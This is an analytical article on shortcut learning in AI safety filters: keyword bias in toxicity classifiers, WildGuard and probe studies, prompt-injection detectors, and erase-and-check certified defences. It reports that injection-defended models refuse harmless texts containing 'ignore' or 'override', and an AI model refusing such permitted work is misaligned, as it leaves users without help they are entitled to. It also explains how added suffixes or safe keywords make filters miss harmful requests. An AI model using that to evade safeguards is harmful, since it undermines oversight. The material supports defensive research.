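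The proof assumes that words and edits are independent, which no human editor achieves, so Gardner and colleagues treat the result as a guideline. The result did fit two datasets that people had already edited. For the median word in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, edits changed the label 43% of the time, and almost every word in the edited questions passed the z-test. In IMDb, a set of film reviews, the edits always changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many correlated words as the originals.

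Models can also learn shortcuts from combinations of words. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. The set is balanced because each word occurs once with each label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the pairs would remove that shortcut, but balancing every combination of words would leave the model nothing to learn from.

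### Identity terms in toxicity detection

Toxicity classifiers had this problem before prompt filters existed. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google company, describe a classifier they trained to detect rude or disrespectful comments, using 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man".

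The cause was that some identity terms appeared disproportionately often in toxic training comments. "Gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments. If about 10% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. Several other identity terms, including "queer" and "homosexual", were also overrepresented in toxic comments, but some, such as "atheist" and "feminist", were about as common there as in comments overall.

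Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms, increasing the training data by less than 4%. They assumed that article text was non-toxic, and 99.5% of the 1,000 passages they checked were. They also matched the additions by length, because toxic comments tended to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. They gave a control version 4,620 random Wikipedia passages instead, to rule out an effect of extra data alone. They trained each version ten times.

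To test the classifiers, they put 51 identity terms into template sentences, half of them toxic, making 77,000 examples. They then added up how far the false-positive rate for each term was from the overall rate:

| | Original | Random additions | Targeted additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread in false-positive rates | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Spread in false-negative rates | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
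| AUC on templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The spread for one classifier cannot exceed 51 because there are 51 terms, so the totals probably cover all ten training runs and are best read as ratios. The targeted passages reduced the spread in false-positive rates by 29%, while the random ones did not reduce it. A smaller spread alone would not prove an improvement, because a classifier that wrongly flagged every term equally often would have a spread of zero. The higher AUC on the templates suggests that the classifier did improve, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary comments. The fix covered only terms the team had thought to list, and much of the unevenness remained.

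*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) later found the same problem in five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Amazon, after sending them about five million queries. The services often relied on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged replies that argued against hate speech and missed hateful messages in coded language. Outsiders cannot inspect the services' training data, so the audit cannot trace these errors to particular counts in that data, as Dixon and colleagues could. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha et al., 2025) reports a similar reliance on keywords in prompt filters.

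## Which words do trained filters react to?

Word counts in the training data show which shortcuts a filter could have learned, but not which ones it uses. Researchers find out by deleting or replacing words in a prompt, or building artificial prompts, and checking how the trained filter's verdict changes.

### Deleting words until the verdict changes

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced a method called input reduction. It starts by measuring how much each word contributes to a model's verdict. If f(y | x) is the probability that the model gives its verdict *y* on the text *x*, the importance of word *i* is

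g(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

Suppose a filter gives a prompt a 0.95 probability of being harmful. If removing the first word lowers the probability to 0.93, and removing the last word instead lowers it to 0.40, the importances of those words are 0.02 and 0.55. The method deletes the least important word, recalculates the importances for the shorter text, and repeats this while the verdict stays the same. The result is an erased subsequence, which is what remains of a prompt after some of its tokens are removed.

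The researchers tried this on models for reading comprehension, SNLI's sentence pairs and questions about images. The models often kept their answers until only one or two words remained. One reading model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" and gave the same answer when the question was just "did". Its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. By contrast, crowd workers scored 81 on reading comprehension with the full questions and 32 with the reduced ones. Workers who compared reduced texts with randomly shortened ones had no consistent preference.

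The remaining words are therefore enough to produce the verdict, but they may not explain the verdict on the full text. A model can be overconfident about fragments because it was never trained to be uncertain about them. When Feng and colleagues trained the reading model to be less certain about reduced questions, the average remnant grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, while accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. An odd remnant is a reason to test whether its words matter in normal prompts.

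### Overfitted phrases in OpenAI's moderation filter

OpenAI used input reduction to look for such words in its own moderation filter. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had noticed that their models could label the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hateful. The phrase appeared in 21 training examples, 17 undesired and 4 safe, and they name this imbalance as a possible cause. The z-test from *Competency Problems* gives the phrase a score of 2.8, below the threshold of about 5 that Gardner and colleagues needed when testing thousands of words, so counting words in the data would probably not have singled it out.

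To find more phrases like it, the team deleted tokens from training examples until the filter's score fell below 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16. The team then checked the remaining tokens against other companies' moderation services and keyword lists, and estimated that about 97% were really unsafe. That suggests the filter usually relied on sensible words. But the other services may have the same shortcuts, as Hartmann and colleagues later found with group terms, so the services' agreement is weaker evidence than a human check would have been.

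The team reviewed the other 3% by hand and found that full stops were adding to the score. Some remnants were long and close to the original example, which suggested that the filter had memorised it. The filter also handled misspelled and spaced-out words badly.

Human testers also found that text containing "#" got high hate scores. Markov and colleagues attributed this to the many hateful training examples that came from academic datasets of short tweets. If so, the filter was treating a feature of the source datasets as evidence of hate.

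### Ranking words by their link to a label

Input reduction examines one text at a time. Tasawong and colleagues instead began with the whole training set, ranked its words by how closely they went with each label, and then tested whether filters reacted to the top words. Their ranking uses local mutual information (LMI):

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here p(w, y) is how often word *w* and label *y* occur together. The logarithm measures how much more likely the label becomes once the word is known. In the earlier example, "write" occurs in 600 of 1,000 harmful prompts and 100 of 1,000 safe ones. Counting by prompt, its LMI for the harmful label is 0.3 × ln(0.857 / 0.5), or 0.16. A word that occurs in six harmful prompts and one safe one has the same logarithm but an LMI of 0.0016.

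Common words therefore tend to rank higher, because they can lower a filter's loss on many examples at once. A rare word, such as the name of a nerve agent, would rank low even if it strongly suggested harm.

The researchers applied LMI to WildGuard's training data. The five tokens most strongly linked to the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Words linked to the harmful label included "Write", "Generate" and "Create". Safe training prompts were typically questions and harmful ones commands, which the researchers attribute to synthetic data generation.

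The keywords were the 100 highest-ranking words for each label. In the average safe training prompt, 33.0% of the words were safe keywords and 16.5% were harmful keywords. In the average harmful training prompt, 9.6% were safe keywords and 34.4% were harmful keywords.

### Lists of words with no meaning

To test whether filters had learned these correlations, Tasawong and colleagues built meaningless prompts from 1 to 100 randomly chosen harmful keywords. They counted every such prompt as safe because it contained no request, and compared these prompts with ones drawn from the model's whole vocabulary.

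The test covered WildGuard and NemoGuard, a guard model that NVIDIA trained on Aegis 2.0, each with keywords from its own training data. Both filters generally flagged more lists as the number of harmful keywords grew, and random words had no comparable effect. Feng and colleagues had shown that models can be confident about nonsense in general, but the comparison with random words shows that these particular keywords raise the score. It's less clear how much they matter in a sentence, where the filter has other evidence.

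The researchers also tested the opposite effect by adding safe keywords to 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench. NemoGuard missed 135 of them (about 20%), up from its normal OR-Bench miss rate of about 6%. WildGuard missed 20 (about 3%), up from about 1%, which is a small increase in absolute terms.

### Keyword shares and errors on six test sets

If a filter relies on keywords, it should make more mistakes when they are distributed differently in the test set than in the training data. The table gives WildGuard's results on six test sets, including two new ones: the moderation examples that OpenAI released with its 2022 paper, and JailbreakBench, a set of 200 safe and harmful prompts. Each pair of numbers gives the average percentage of safe keywords, then of harmful keywords.

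| Prompts | Keywords in safe prompts | Keywords in harmful prompts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard training data | 33.0 / 16.5 | 9.6 / 34.4 | – | – |
| WildGuardMix test part | 17.5 / 27.6 | 10.6 / 34.7 | 92.6 | 85.1 |
| OR-Bench | 14.6 / 29.8 | 18.4 / 28.3 | 39.9 | 99.2 |
| OpenAI moderation | 7.3 / 26.3 | 7.4 / 24.7 | 58.2 | 95.8 |
| ToxicChat | 10.7 / 23.8 | 8.5 / 30.5 | 57.4 | 91.2 |
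| XSTest | 29.4 / 13.2 | 36.2 / 13.5 | 98.4 | 91.5 |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7 / 31.2 | 2.5 / 34.3 | 68.8 | 99.0 |

WildGuard's precision was 98.4% on XSTest but 39.9% on OR-Bench, where it flagged about three safe prompts for every two harmful ones. Tasawong and colleagues attribute the gap to vocabulary. The safe prompts in XSTest contain harmful and safe keywords in nearly the same proportions as the safe training prompts, while those in OR-Bench contain twice as many harmful keywords as safe ones.

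Vocabulary may well contribute, but the two test sets also differ in other ways. WildGuard was trained partly on prompts modelled on XSTest's safe questions. The keyword study used only the hard subset of OR-Bench's safe prompts. Precision also depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in each set. The safe prompts in WildGuardMix's test split have almost the same keyword shares as those in OR-Bench, yet WildGuard's precision on that split was 92.6%.

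WildGuard's results on XSTest's harmful prompts are even harder to explain by keywords alone. These prompts contain more safe keywords and fewer harmful ones than the safe prompts WildGuard trained on, so a filter that only counted keywords would have passed most of them, but WildGuard caught 91.5%. Similarly, by NemoGuard's own keyword lists, the harmful prompts in five of the six test sets contain more safe keywords than harmful ones. The ratio is about four to one in JailbreakBench, yet NemoGuard caught 93% of the harmful prompts there and between 70% and 94% in the other four of those sets. Keywords clearly influence both filters, but both must also be using something else.

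### Subtracting the effect of keywords

Tasawong and colleagues also tried to correct WildGuard without retraining it. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which removes most of the meaning but keeps every keyword, and ran the filter on the shuffled version. They treated that score as the keywords' contribution and subtracted part of it:

corrected score = f(X) − α · λ · f(shuffled X)

Here *f* is the filter's raw score before it is squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The setting α controls the strength of the correction, and λ depends on the share of keywords in the prompt. The researchers corrected for harmful keywords and safe keywords separately. These are the averages over the six test sets:

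| WildGuard | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 93.6 | 69.2 | 79.6 |
| Harmful keywords, α = 0.6 | 90.9 | 72.7 | 80.8 |
| Harmful keywords, α = 1.0 | 86.3 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Safe keywords, α = 1.0 | 95.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 |

At full strength, the correction for harmful keywords raised WildGuard's precision by 5.8 points. It also lowered recall by 7.3 points, which more than doubled the share of harmful prompts that WildGuard missed, from 6.4% to 13.7%. F1 improved slightly. Correcting for safe keywords reduced misses but increased false alarms.

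The loss is not surprising, because many of the filter's correct verdicts also depended on those words. A shuffled request about a nerve agent still contains the agent's name, so the correction subtracts some of the real evidence for flagging it. The method also requires running the filter twice on every prompt. A developer who only wants fewer false alarms could try raising the threshold instead, although WildGuard's verdicts, right or wrong, have such high confidence that this might not change many of them.

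### Probes that respond to the form of a request

A probe takes a language model's activations as input instead of the text itself, which might make it better at detecting meaning. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *False Sense of Security* with probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on the last layer's activations at the last token, using at most 500 prompts each from one safe dataset and one harmful dataset.

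The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. The researchers then trained probes on harmful prompts from BeaverTails and harmless instructions from Alpaca, and tested them on AdvBench, where they caught only 12% to 43% of the harmful requests. When ForbiddenQuestions replaced BeaverTails, the probes caught between 0.4% and 15%. Recall fell for all seven models, and only the harmful training data had changed, so that change must have caused the drop.

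A likely reason, judging by the name ForbiddenQuestions, is that the harmful training prompts are mostly questions and the safe ones are instructions. A probe could then separate them by form and would classify AdvBench's commands as safe. This would be the reverse of WildGuard's shortcut. However, the recall figures all depend on one fixed threshold, and thresholds transfer poorly between datasets, so the probes may rank harmful prompts above safe ones more reliably than the figures suggest.

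Wang and colleagues next trained naive Bayes classifiers on single words and on sequences of two or three words, to see how well a classifier could do with words alone. These classifiers add up evidence from words, much as in the earlier "write" example. Their accuracy on the same-dataset tests ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. A classifier can evidently pass such a test without understanding harm, but that doesn't prove the probes also relied on words alone.

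The more direct test used cleaned datasets, in which GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of the cleaned ones. The researchers then had GPT-4o reword the cleaned prompts without changing their meaning. The table shows how many harmless prompts the probes trained with Alpaca flagged before and after the rewording.

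| Model under the probe | AdvBench, cleaned | AdvBench, reworded | HarmBench, cleaned | HarmBench, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Rewording the prompts didn't change their harmless meaning, so the probes were responding to some feature of the wording. The researchers call this feature an instructional pattern, but rewording can change length, vocabulary and fluency as well as sentence form. Some of the cleaned prompts may also have been odd English, because the researchers asked GPT-4o for replacements that sounded like the original words. Rewording the harmful originals as well would have shown whether the probes could still detect harm in the new form.

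Alarming words had an effect too. On XSTest's safe prompts, the probes had false-positive rates of 40% to 80%.

Several controls rule out simpler explanations. Probes trained on BeaverTails caught only 23% to 46% of AdvBench prompts across the first, middle and last layers of three models. Two other kinds of classifier, one of them a small neural network, also failed on the cleaned prompts. Probes on models without instruction training failed on AdvBench too, doing slightly worse than probes on the instruction-trained version in one model family and slightly better in two.

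When asked directly whether prompts from the original datasets were harmful, the language models themselves were right on at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench and at least 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly. The information was available in the models, but a probe trained on two narrow datasets did not learn to extract it. Wang and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower conclusion than their claim that probing in general is at fault, because they did not train probes on a broad mixture of datasets with safe and harmful prompts in the same form.

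### Harmless text that contains words from attacks

Some filters look for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The harmful examples they are trained on often contain words such as "ignore" and "override". Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested five of these filters on 113 harmless prompts from the NotInject test set, each containing three words common in attacks. They then deleted those words and ran the filters again. The first column below gives the false-positive rate on about 4,000 other safe prompts.

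| Filter | Other safe prompts | With attack words | Same prompts, words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The researchers say that a single attack word can raise false refusals by up to 50%. That figure seems to come from Lakera Guard, whose rate rose from 9.1% on one set of prompts to 58.5% on another. Deleting the attack words from the second set lowered its rate by only 11 points, so most of the gap must come from something else in those prompts. ProtectAI's rate fell by 30 points when the words were deleted, which is much better evidence that it reacts to them. Deepset's rate hardly changed, but it was already flagging two thirds of ordinary safe prompts.

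Developers can also train the chatbot itself to resist prompt injection. In *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026), two of the same researchers tested Llama 3 and Mistral models trained with two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign. They used 61 harmless technical texts containing words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". One text explained how to ignore whitespace when comparing two versions of a file.

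| Model | Refused, general texts | Refused, security texts | Refused, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 21 of 30 | 22 of 31 | 43 of 61 |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 1 of 30 | 14 of 31 | 15 of 61 |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 2 of 30 | 20 of 31 | 22 of 61 |

The StruQ model refused about 70% of the texts regardless of topic. The SecAlign models mostly refused when one of the words appeared alongside security terms, so for them the combination seems to matter more than the word itself.

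Li and Zhao picked the 61 texts from a larger trial because defended models had refused them and the original models had not, so these figures do not show how often the models refuse technical writing in general. They also did not test the same texts with the words replaced, so other features of the writing may have contributed to the refusals.

### Tracing a reaction back to the training data

Deleting or replacing a word can show that a trained filter is sensitive to it, but not where the sensitivity came from. Most filters start as language models pretrained on large amounts of text, and they may have associated a word with danger before being trained on labelled prompts. A strong correlation in the training data doesn't establish the source either. In *UNMASK*, two classifiers trained on the same sentence pairs relied on different numbers of features.

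Li and colleagues tested models on the 113 prompts before and after defence training, which helps to narrow down the cause. The original Llama 3 refused 7% of the prompts, compared with 12% after StruQ and 16% after SecAlign. Mistral's refusals rose from 3% to 15% after StruQ but fell to zero after SecAlign. Defence training therefore changed how the models responded, though not always for the worse. But each method used its own examples and training procedure, so the comparison cannot show that the frequency of "ignore" in the attack examples caused the changes.

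To establish that, a developer would have to train the same filter twice, changing only how often the word appears with each label. Dixon and colleagues came close to this test for identity terms by comparing targeted additions to the training data with random ones.

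## What does adding erased versions of prompts to the training data do?

Feng and colleagues deleted words from texts to see what a trained model relied on. A safety filter can also delete words in normal use, to remove text an attacker has added to disguise a harmful request. The filter then has to classify many erased versions of each prompt, and ordinary training data contain hardly any examples of these. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, therefore created erased versions and added them to the training data, but only to the safe class.

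Erase-and-check has a sound proof about harmful prompts, but the proof covers less than a certified score of 100% suggests. The one-sided training data may also have created a new shortcut.

### Deleting from the end

The method is a defence against text that makes a filter or chatbot miss a harmful request. Such text can be gibberish. In the AdvBench researchers' attack, it is about 20 tokens long, longer than the average AdvBench request.

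Erase-and-check works with any safety filter. The simplest version assumes that the attacker's text comes at the end of the prompt:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt. If the filter flags it, return "harmful" and stop.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what remains. If the filter flags that, return "harmful" and stop.
3. Keep deleting and checking until *d* tokens are gone.
4. If the filter has flagged nothing, return "safe".

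The developer chooses *d*, the maximum erase length.

As a harmless example, suppose a filter should flag requests for bread recipes, but a few nonsense words at the end of a prompt make it fail. The prompt is "tell me how to bake bread purple seven lamp", each word is one token, and *d* is 4.

| Tokens erased | Text the filter checks | Filter's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | tell me how to bake bread purple seven lamp | Safe |
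| 1 | tell me how to bake bread purple seven | Safe |
| 2 | tell me how to bake bread purple | Safe |
| 3 | tell me how to bake bread | Harmful |

The method stops at the fourth check and labels the whole prompt harmful. It never has to work out which words the attacker added.

### Text added anywhere

An attacker could also put the nonsense in the middle, as in "tell me purple seven how to bake bread". Kumar and colleagues call this insertion, and their version of the method for it deletes every possible block of up to *d* neighbouring tokens. They call it infusion when the added tokens are scattered, as in "tell purple me how seven to bake bread". The method then has to delete every possible set of up to *d* tokens.

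For a prompt of *n* tokens, the number of checks grows roughly in proportion to *d* for suffixes, *nd* for insertions and *n* to the power *d* for infusions. These are the totals for a prompt of 30 tokens, including the check on the full prompt:

| Mode | Position of the added tokens | Checks with d = 6 | Checks with d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | At the end | 7 | 21 |
| Insertion | In one block anywhere | 166 | 411 |
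| Infusion | Scattered | 768,212 | About 1.05 billion |

Infusion mode quickly becomes impractical as the number of tokens to erase grows. With a small classifier on one high-end graphics processor, checking a safe prompt took 0.32 seconds when the method erased up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for up to four and 28.11 seconds for up to six. Kumar and colleagues knew of no actual attack that scatters its tokens through a prompt, and included this mode to show that the method could handle one.

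The method can also handle several inserted blocks, but the number of checks grows as (*nd*)^*k* for *k* blocks. In a trial on 30 safe prompts, allowing two blocks instead of one made the method much slower and caused more false alarms.

### The guarantee and its proof

Let F(P) be 1 if the filter flags the prompt P and 0 if it doesn't, and let EC be the same for erase-and-check. Let α be any added text of at most *d* tokens, in a position that the chosen mode allows. For any collection of harmful prompts,

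average of EC(P + α) ≥ average of F(P)

In other words, the recall of erase-and-check on the altered prompts is at least as high as the filter's recall on the originals.

The inequality holds because the method tries every permitted deletion of up to *d* tokens, including the one that removes exactly α and leaves P. If the filter flags P, the method flags P + α, so every prompt that adds 1 to the right-hand average also adds 1 to the left-hand average. If the filter's answers are partly random, the same argument applies to its probability of flagging each prompt.

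This is a certificate, meaning a proof that no edit of a stated kind and size can change a verdict. The proof doesn't depend on how the filter works or how the attacker chose the text. A developer can calculate the certified recall by measuring the filter's recall on ordinary harmful prompts, without running any attacks. The certified recall is the same for every *d* and every mode, but a larger *d* takes more computing time and creates more opportunities for false alarms.

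The guarantee holds only if the filter detects the harmful prompt left after deleting the added text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) examines this condition.

### Why fragments of safe prompts need a safe label

A safe prompt has to pass every check, because a single flag is enough to block it. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 1% of safe texts and its errors are independent. With 21 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

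1 − 0.99²¹ = 0.19

so the method would refuse 19% of safe prompts. With 411 checks, it would refuse 98%. To keep the total at 2% over 21 checks, the filter could wrongly flag only about one text in a thousand.

In practice the checks aren't independent, because neighbouring texts differ by one token and a filter that passes one will usually pass the next. The total error rate should therefore be below 19%. But the error rate on fragments may be well above 1%, given the overconfidence about fragments that Feng and colleagues found. The filter has to pass the fragment "Explain the basic principles behind the" as reliably as the full question about economics.

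Kumar and colleagues tried two filters and handled fragments differently in each. They used Llama 2, a general language model from Meta, without further training and instructed it to answer "not harmful" if a request was unclear, or if it was too short and incomplete. They trained the other filter, a small text classifier called DistilBERT, on fragments.

### The training recipe

The harmful prompts were the 520 requests in AdvBench. For the safe prompts, the researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT for 100 "safe and useful prompts for an LLM" until they had 520. The examples in the paper read like homework questions, on subjects such as solar energy, Halloween traditions and Marie Curie. Safe and harmful prompts are similar in length, averaging 13.7 and 15.5 tokens respectively.

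The researchers put 400 prompts from each class into the training set and 120 into the test set. They then made erased copies of the safe training prompts to match each mode. They cut different numbers of tokens from the end for the suffix filter, removed blocks of tokens for the insertion filter, and removed sets of up to three tokens for the infusion filter.

They did not add erased versions of the harmful prompts, because "subsequences of harmful prompts need not be harmful". For example, "Write a step-by-step guide for" could begin a harmful or harmless request. If the training data labelled it harmful, the filter would learn to flag it, and erase-and-check would refuse any safe prompt that began that way.

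The erased copies made the safe class much larger. A 14-token prompt can be truncated in 13 ways, so adding every truncation would turn 400 safe prompts of that length into 5,600, against 400 harmful ones. The researchers compensated by weighting the two classes differently in the loss and by repeating harmful examples. At a ratio of 14 to 1, for instance, multiplying the loss on each harmful example by 14 would give both classes equal influence.

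### How well it worked

Llama 2 flagged 92% of the 520 harmful prompts, and DistilBERT flagged all 120 in its test set. By the theorem, these are also the certified recalls of erase-and-check. The Llama 2 figure is an average over 60,000 runs, because the model's answers vary from run to run.

The theorem gives no guarantee for safe prompts, so the researchers measured how many the method passed:

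| Filter and mode | Safe prompts tested | Most tokens erased | Passed as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, suffix | 520 | 20 | 97% |
| DistilBERT, suffix | 120 | 20 | 98% |
| DistilBERT, insertion | 120 | 30 | 98.3% |
| DistilBERT, infusion | 120 | 6 | 99.2% |

Llama 2 did worse with insertions, and its accuracy and speed fell so much by 12 erased tokens that the researchers stopped there. They think DistilBERT held up better because its training data included erased copies. That is plausible, especially since the infusion filter could handle six missing tokens after training on copies that lacked at most three. But DistilBERT was also trained on 800 original prompts from the same sources, while Llama 2 was not trained on the task. Retraining DistilBERT without the erased copies would show how much they contributed.

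The tests of long deletions are also less demanding than they look, because the average safe prompt has about 14 tokens and nothing remains to check after 14 deletions. Raising the limit from 20 to 30 therefore adds hardly any work. In insertion mode, DistilBERT's accuracy was 98.3% at limits of 10, 20 and 30, and the running time rose from 0.28 to 0.30 seconds. A safe prompt of several hundred tokens would go through the full number of checks, and results on short prompts give little idea of how often the method would refuse it.

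Training on erased copies did not make DistilBERT itself resistant to added text. When attacked directly, without the erasing step, the filter let through every harmful prompt that had 20 added tokens. The protection came from the many checks, and the extra training data helped safe prompts pass them.

Kumar and colleagues also tested three versions that need less computation, none of which has a guarantee. One checks a random sample of the truncated prompts. With a 30% sample, it caught over 90% of the attacked prompts. When the added text is 20 tokens long and *d* is 20, only one truncation removes all of it, and a 30% sample includes that truncation only 30% of the time. So removing part of the added text must often have been enough to defeat this attack, though a different attack might still work with part of its text removed.

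Another version repeatedly deletes the token whose removal most raises the harmful score. After nine deletions, it caught over 94% of attacked prompts and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of safe ones. The third version, which uses gradients to choose which tokens to delete, caught 76% of attacked prompts.

### Requiring a majority instead of one flag

Randomised smoothing is a more established way to get a certificate. It runs a classifier on many altered copies of an input and returns the majority verdict. Kumar and colleagues built a version for suffixes, which checks the full prompt and its *d* truncations and flags the prompt only if the filter flags more than half of them. They proved that the longest added text this vote could possibly certify against is

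min(s − 1, ⌊d/2⌋)

where *s* is the number of these versions that the filter flags when nobody has added any text, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With *d* = 20, the limit is 10 tokens at best. If the filter flags only four versions of the clean prompt, the limit is 3 tokens, however large *d* is. On 50 AdvBench prompts, erase-and-check had a much higher certified recall than this upper limit for all but very short additions.

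The comparison favours erase-and-check in two ways. A filter that has learned to pass fragments will have a low *s*, so the training that helps erase-and-check hurts voting. Voting can also protect a safe verdict, whereas under erase-and-check anyone can get a safe prompt refused by adding a short harmful passage to it. Kumar and colleagues consider such an attack pointless because few users want their own requests refused. But a prompt may include text written by someone else, such as an email to summarise, and that person might want the request to fail.

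### Missing words as a sign of safety

The way the researchers built the training data could teach the filter a shortcut. This is an inference, as they did not measure it.

In the suffix training set, every truncated prompt is safe. If each safe prompt has 13 truncated copies, 13 out of 14 safe examples are incomplete, while every harmful one is complete. A simple classifier of the kind used in the "write" example would treat an incomplete text as conclusive evidence of safety. A complete text would add

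ln(1 / (1/14)) = ln 14 = 2.64

to the log-odds of harm, which is more than "write" added in that example.

Reweighting does not remove this correlation. It changes how much the harmful class counts as a whole, but the share of incomplete texts stays at 13 in 14 for safe examples and zero for harmful ones. Repeating harmful examples does not remove the correlation either, because the repeats are also complete.

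DistilBERT evidently did not treat every complete sentence as harmful, since it labeled all 120 safe test prompts as safe when they were complete. It is harder to tell whether it treated incomplete sentences as safe. This shortcut wouldn't invalidate the certificate for a complete harmful request, because the certificate depends on how the filter labels the original text. But people often type a few keywords or leave out small words, and a filter that treated missing words as a sign of safety might pass harmful requests written this way. The theorem would then guarantee nothing for them, since F(P) would be zero. AdvBench consists mostly of complete commands, so its test prompts can't show whether DistilBERT has this weakness.

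A developer could check by shortening harmful prompts in ways that leave the request clear, asking annotators to confirm that it is still harmful, and comparing the filter's recall before and after.

Adding the erased copies may have introduced one false cue, but it may also have weakened another, which is final punctuation. Of the ten examples printed in the paper, all five safe prompts end in a full stop or question mark, and none of the five harmful ones do. If this holds across the dataset, a filter trained only on the originals could separate the classes by their final punctuation. Cutting the last token from a safe prompt usually removes that punctuation, so with the erased copies the filter also trains on many safe texts without it.

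### Fragments with a different meaning

Kumar and colleagues point out that a fragment of a harmful prompt can be harmless. A fragment of a safe prompt can also be harmful, but the recipe still labels it safe. For example, erasing the last few tokens of "How do I shoot my neighbour's wedding?", a question about photography, leaves "How do I shoot my neighbour". In insertion or infusion mode, erasing "not" from "Explain how not to start a kitchen fire" turns it into a request for the opposite.

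Such errors are probably rare when the safe prompts are about Marie Curie and solar energy, but they should be more common when the safe prompts are borderline. A developer who added erased copies of borderline prompts without reading them might teach the filter to pass some plainly harmful sentences.

Better labels would fix the training data but not the conflict when the method is in use. If the filter correctly flags "How do I shoot my neighbour", the theorem guarantees that erase-and-check will also flag every version with up to *d* tokens added at the end, even when the added text makes the request harmless, as in the question about the wedding. The developer has to accept either a miss on the short prompt or a false alarm on the long one, whereas an ordinary filter could in principle get both right.

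### What a certified 100% leaves open

A filter that flags every prompt has a certified recall of 100%, but it is useless because it flags the safe prompts too. Any report of certified recall therefore needs to include the false-positive rate, measured with the full erasing procedure on the kinds of safe prompts that users actually write.

DistilBERT's 100% also comes from a small sample. Suppose its true miss rate is *p*. The chance of no misses in 120 independent prompts is (1 − p)¹²⁰, which falls to 5% when

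p = 1 − 0.05^(1/120) = 0.025

The 95% upper bound on the miss rate for harmful prompts is therefore about 2.5%. In insertion mode, the method wrongly flagged 2 of 120 safe prompts, so the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 5% on the rate of false alarms.

Even these bounds are optimistic, because they hold only if the 120 examples are independent. AdvBench contains many near-copies, and the training and test prompts come from the same list, so some test prompts probably had very similar prompts in the training data.

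The safe and harmful prompts also differ in phrasing. The printed safe examples ask the model to describe or explain something, or to answer a question about a general topic, while the harmful ones mostly tell it to write, create or develop something. A filter could learn this difference and get a perfect score on both test sets. The theorem would still hold, because it concerns only whether the filter flags the original prompt, not why. But the certified recall would then apply to prompts phrased like those in AdvBench, and might not cover a harmful question phrased like homework.

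### Deleting from both classes

If missing words are a problem because they occur in only one class, one alternative is to delete tokens from both. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) did this for malware detection, where a classifier reads the bytes of a program file. During training, it replaced every file, malicious or benign, with a copy that had bytes deleted at random. The deletion rate was the same for both classes, so missing bytes did not indicate a file's label. The main training set had 20,768 malicious and 20,948 benign files.

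In use, the classifier evaluates 1,000 random copies of a file and returns the majority verdict. The resulting certificate covers added, deleted and replaced bytes, and applies to both verdicts.

The certificate depends on the probability *p* of deleting each byte. Suppose an attacker replaces *r* bytes. The deletions remove all *r* of the affected positions with probability p^r, and the remaining bytes are then the same as if nobody had changed the file. In every other case, the proof assumes the worst. If μ is the share of copies of the original file that support the verdict, the share for the altered file is at least

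μ − 1 + p^r

The verdict is secure while this stays above one half, so the number of edits that the method can certify is

r = ⌊ ln(1.5 − μ) / ln p ⌋

When 90% of the input is deleted, a unanimous vote certifies 6 edits and a 90% vote certifies 4. Certifying more edits requires deleting more.

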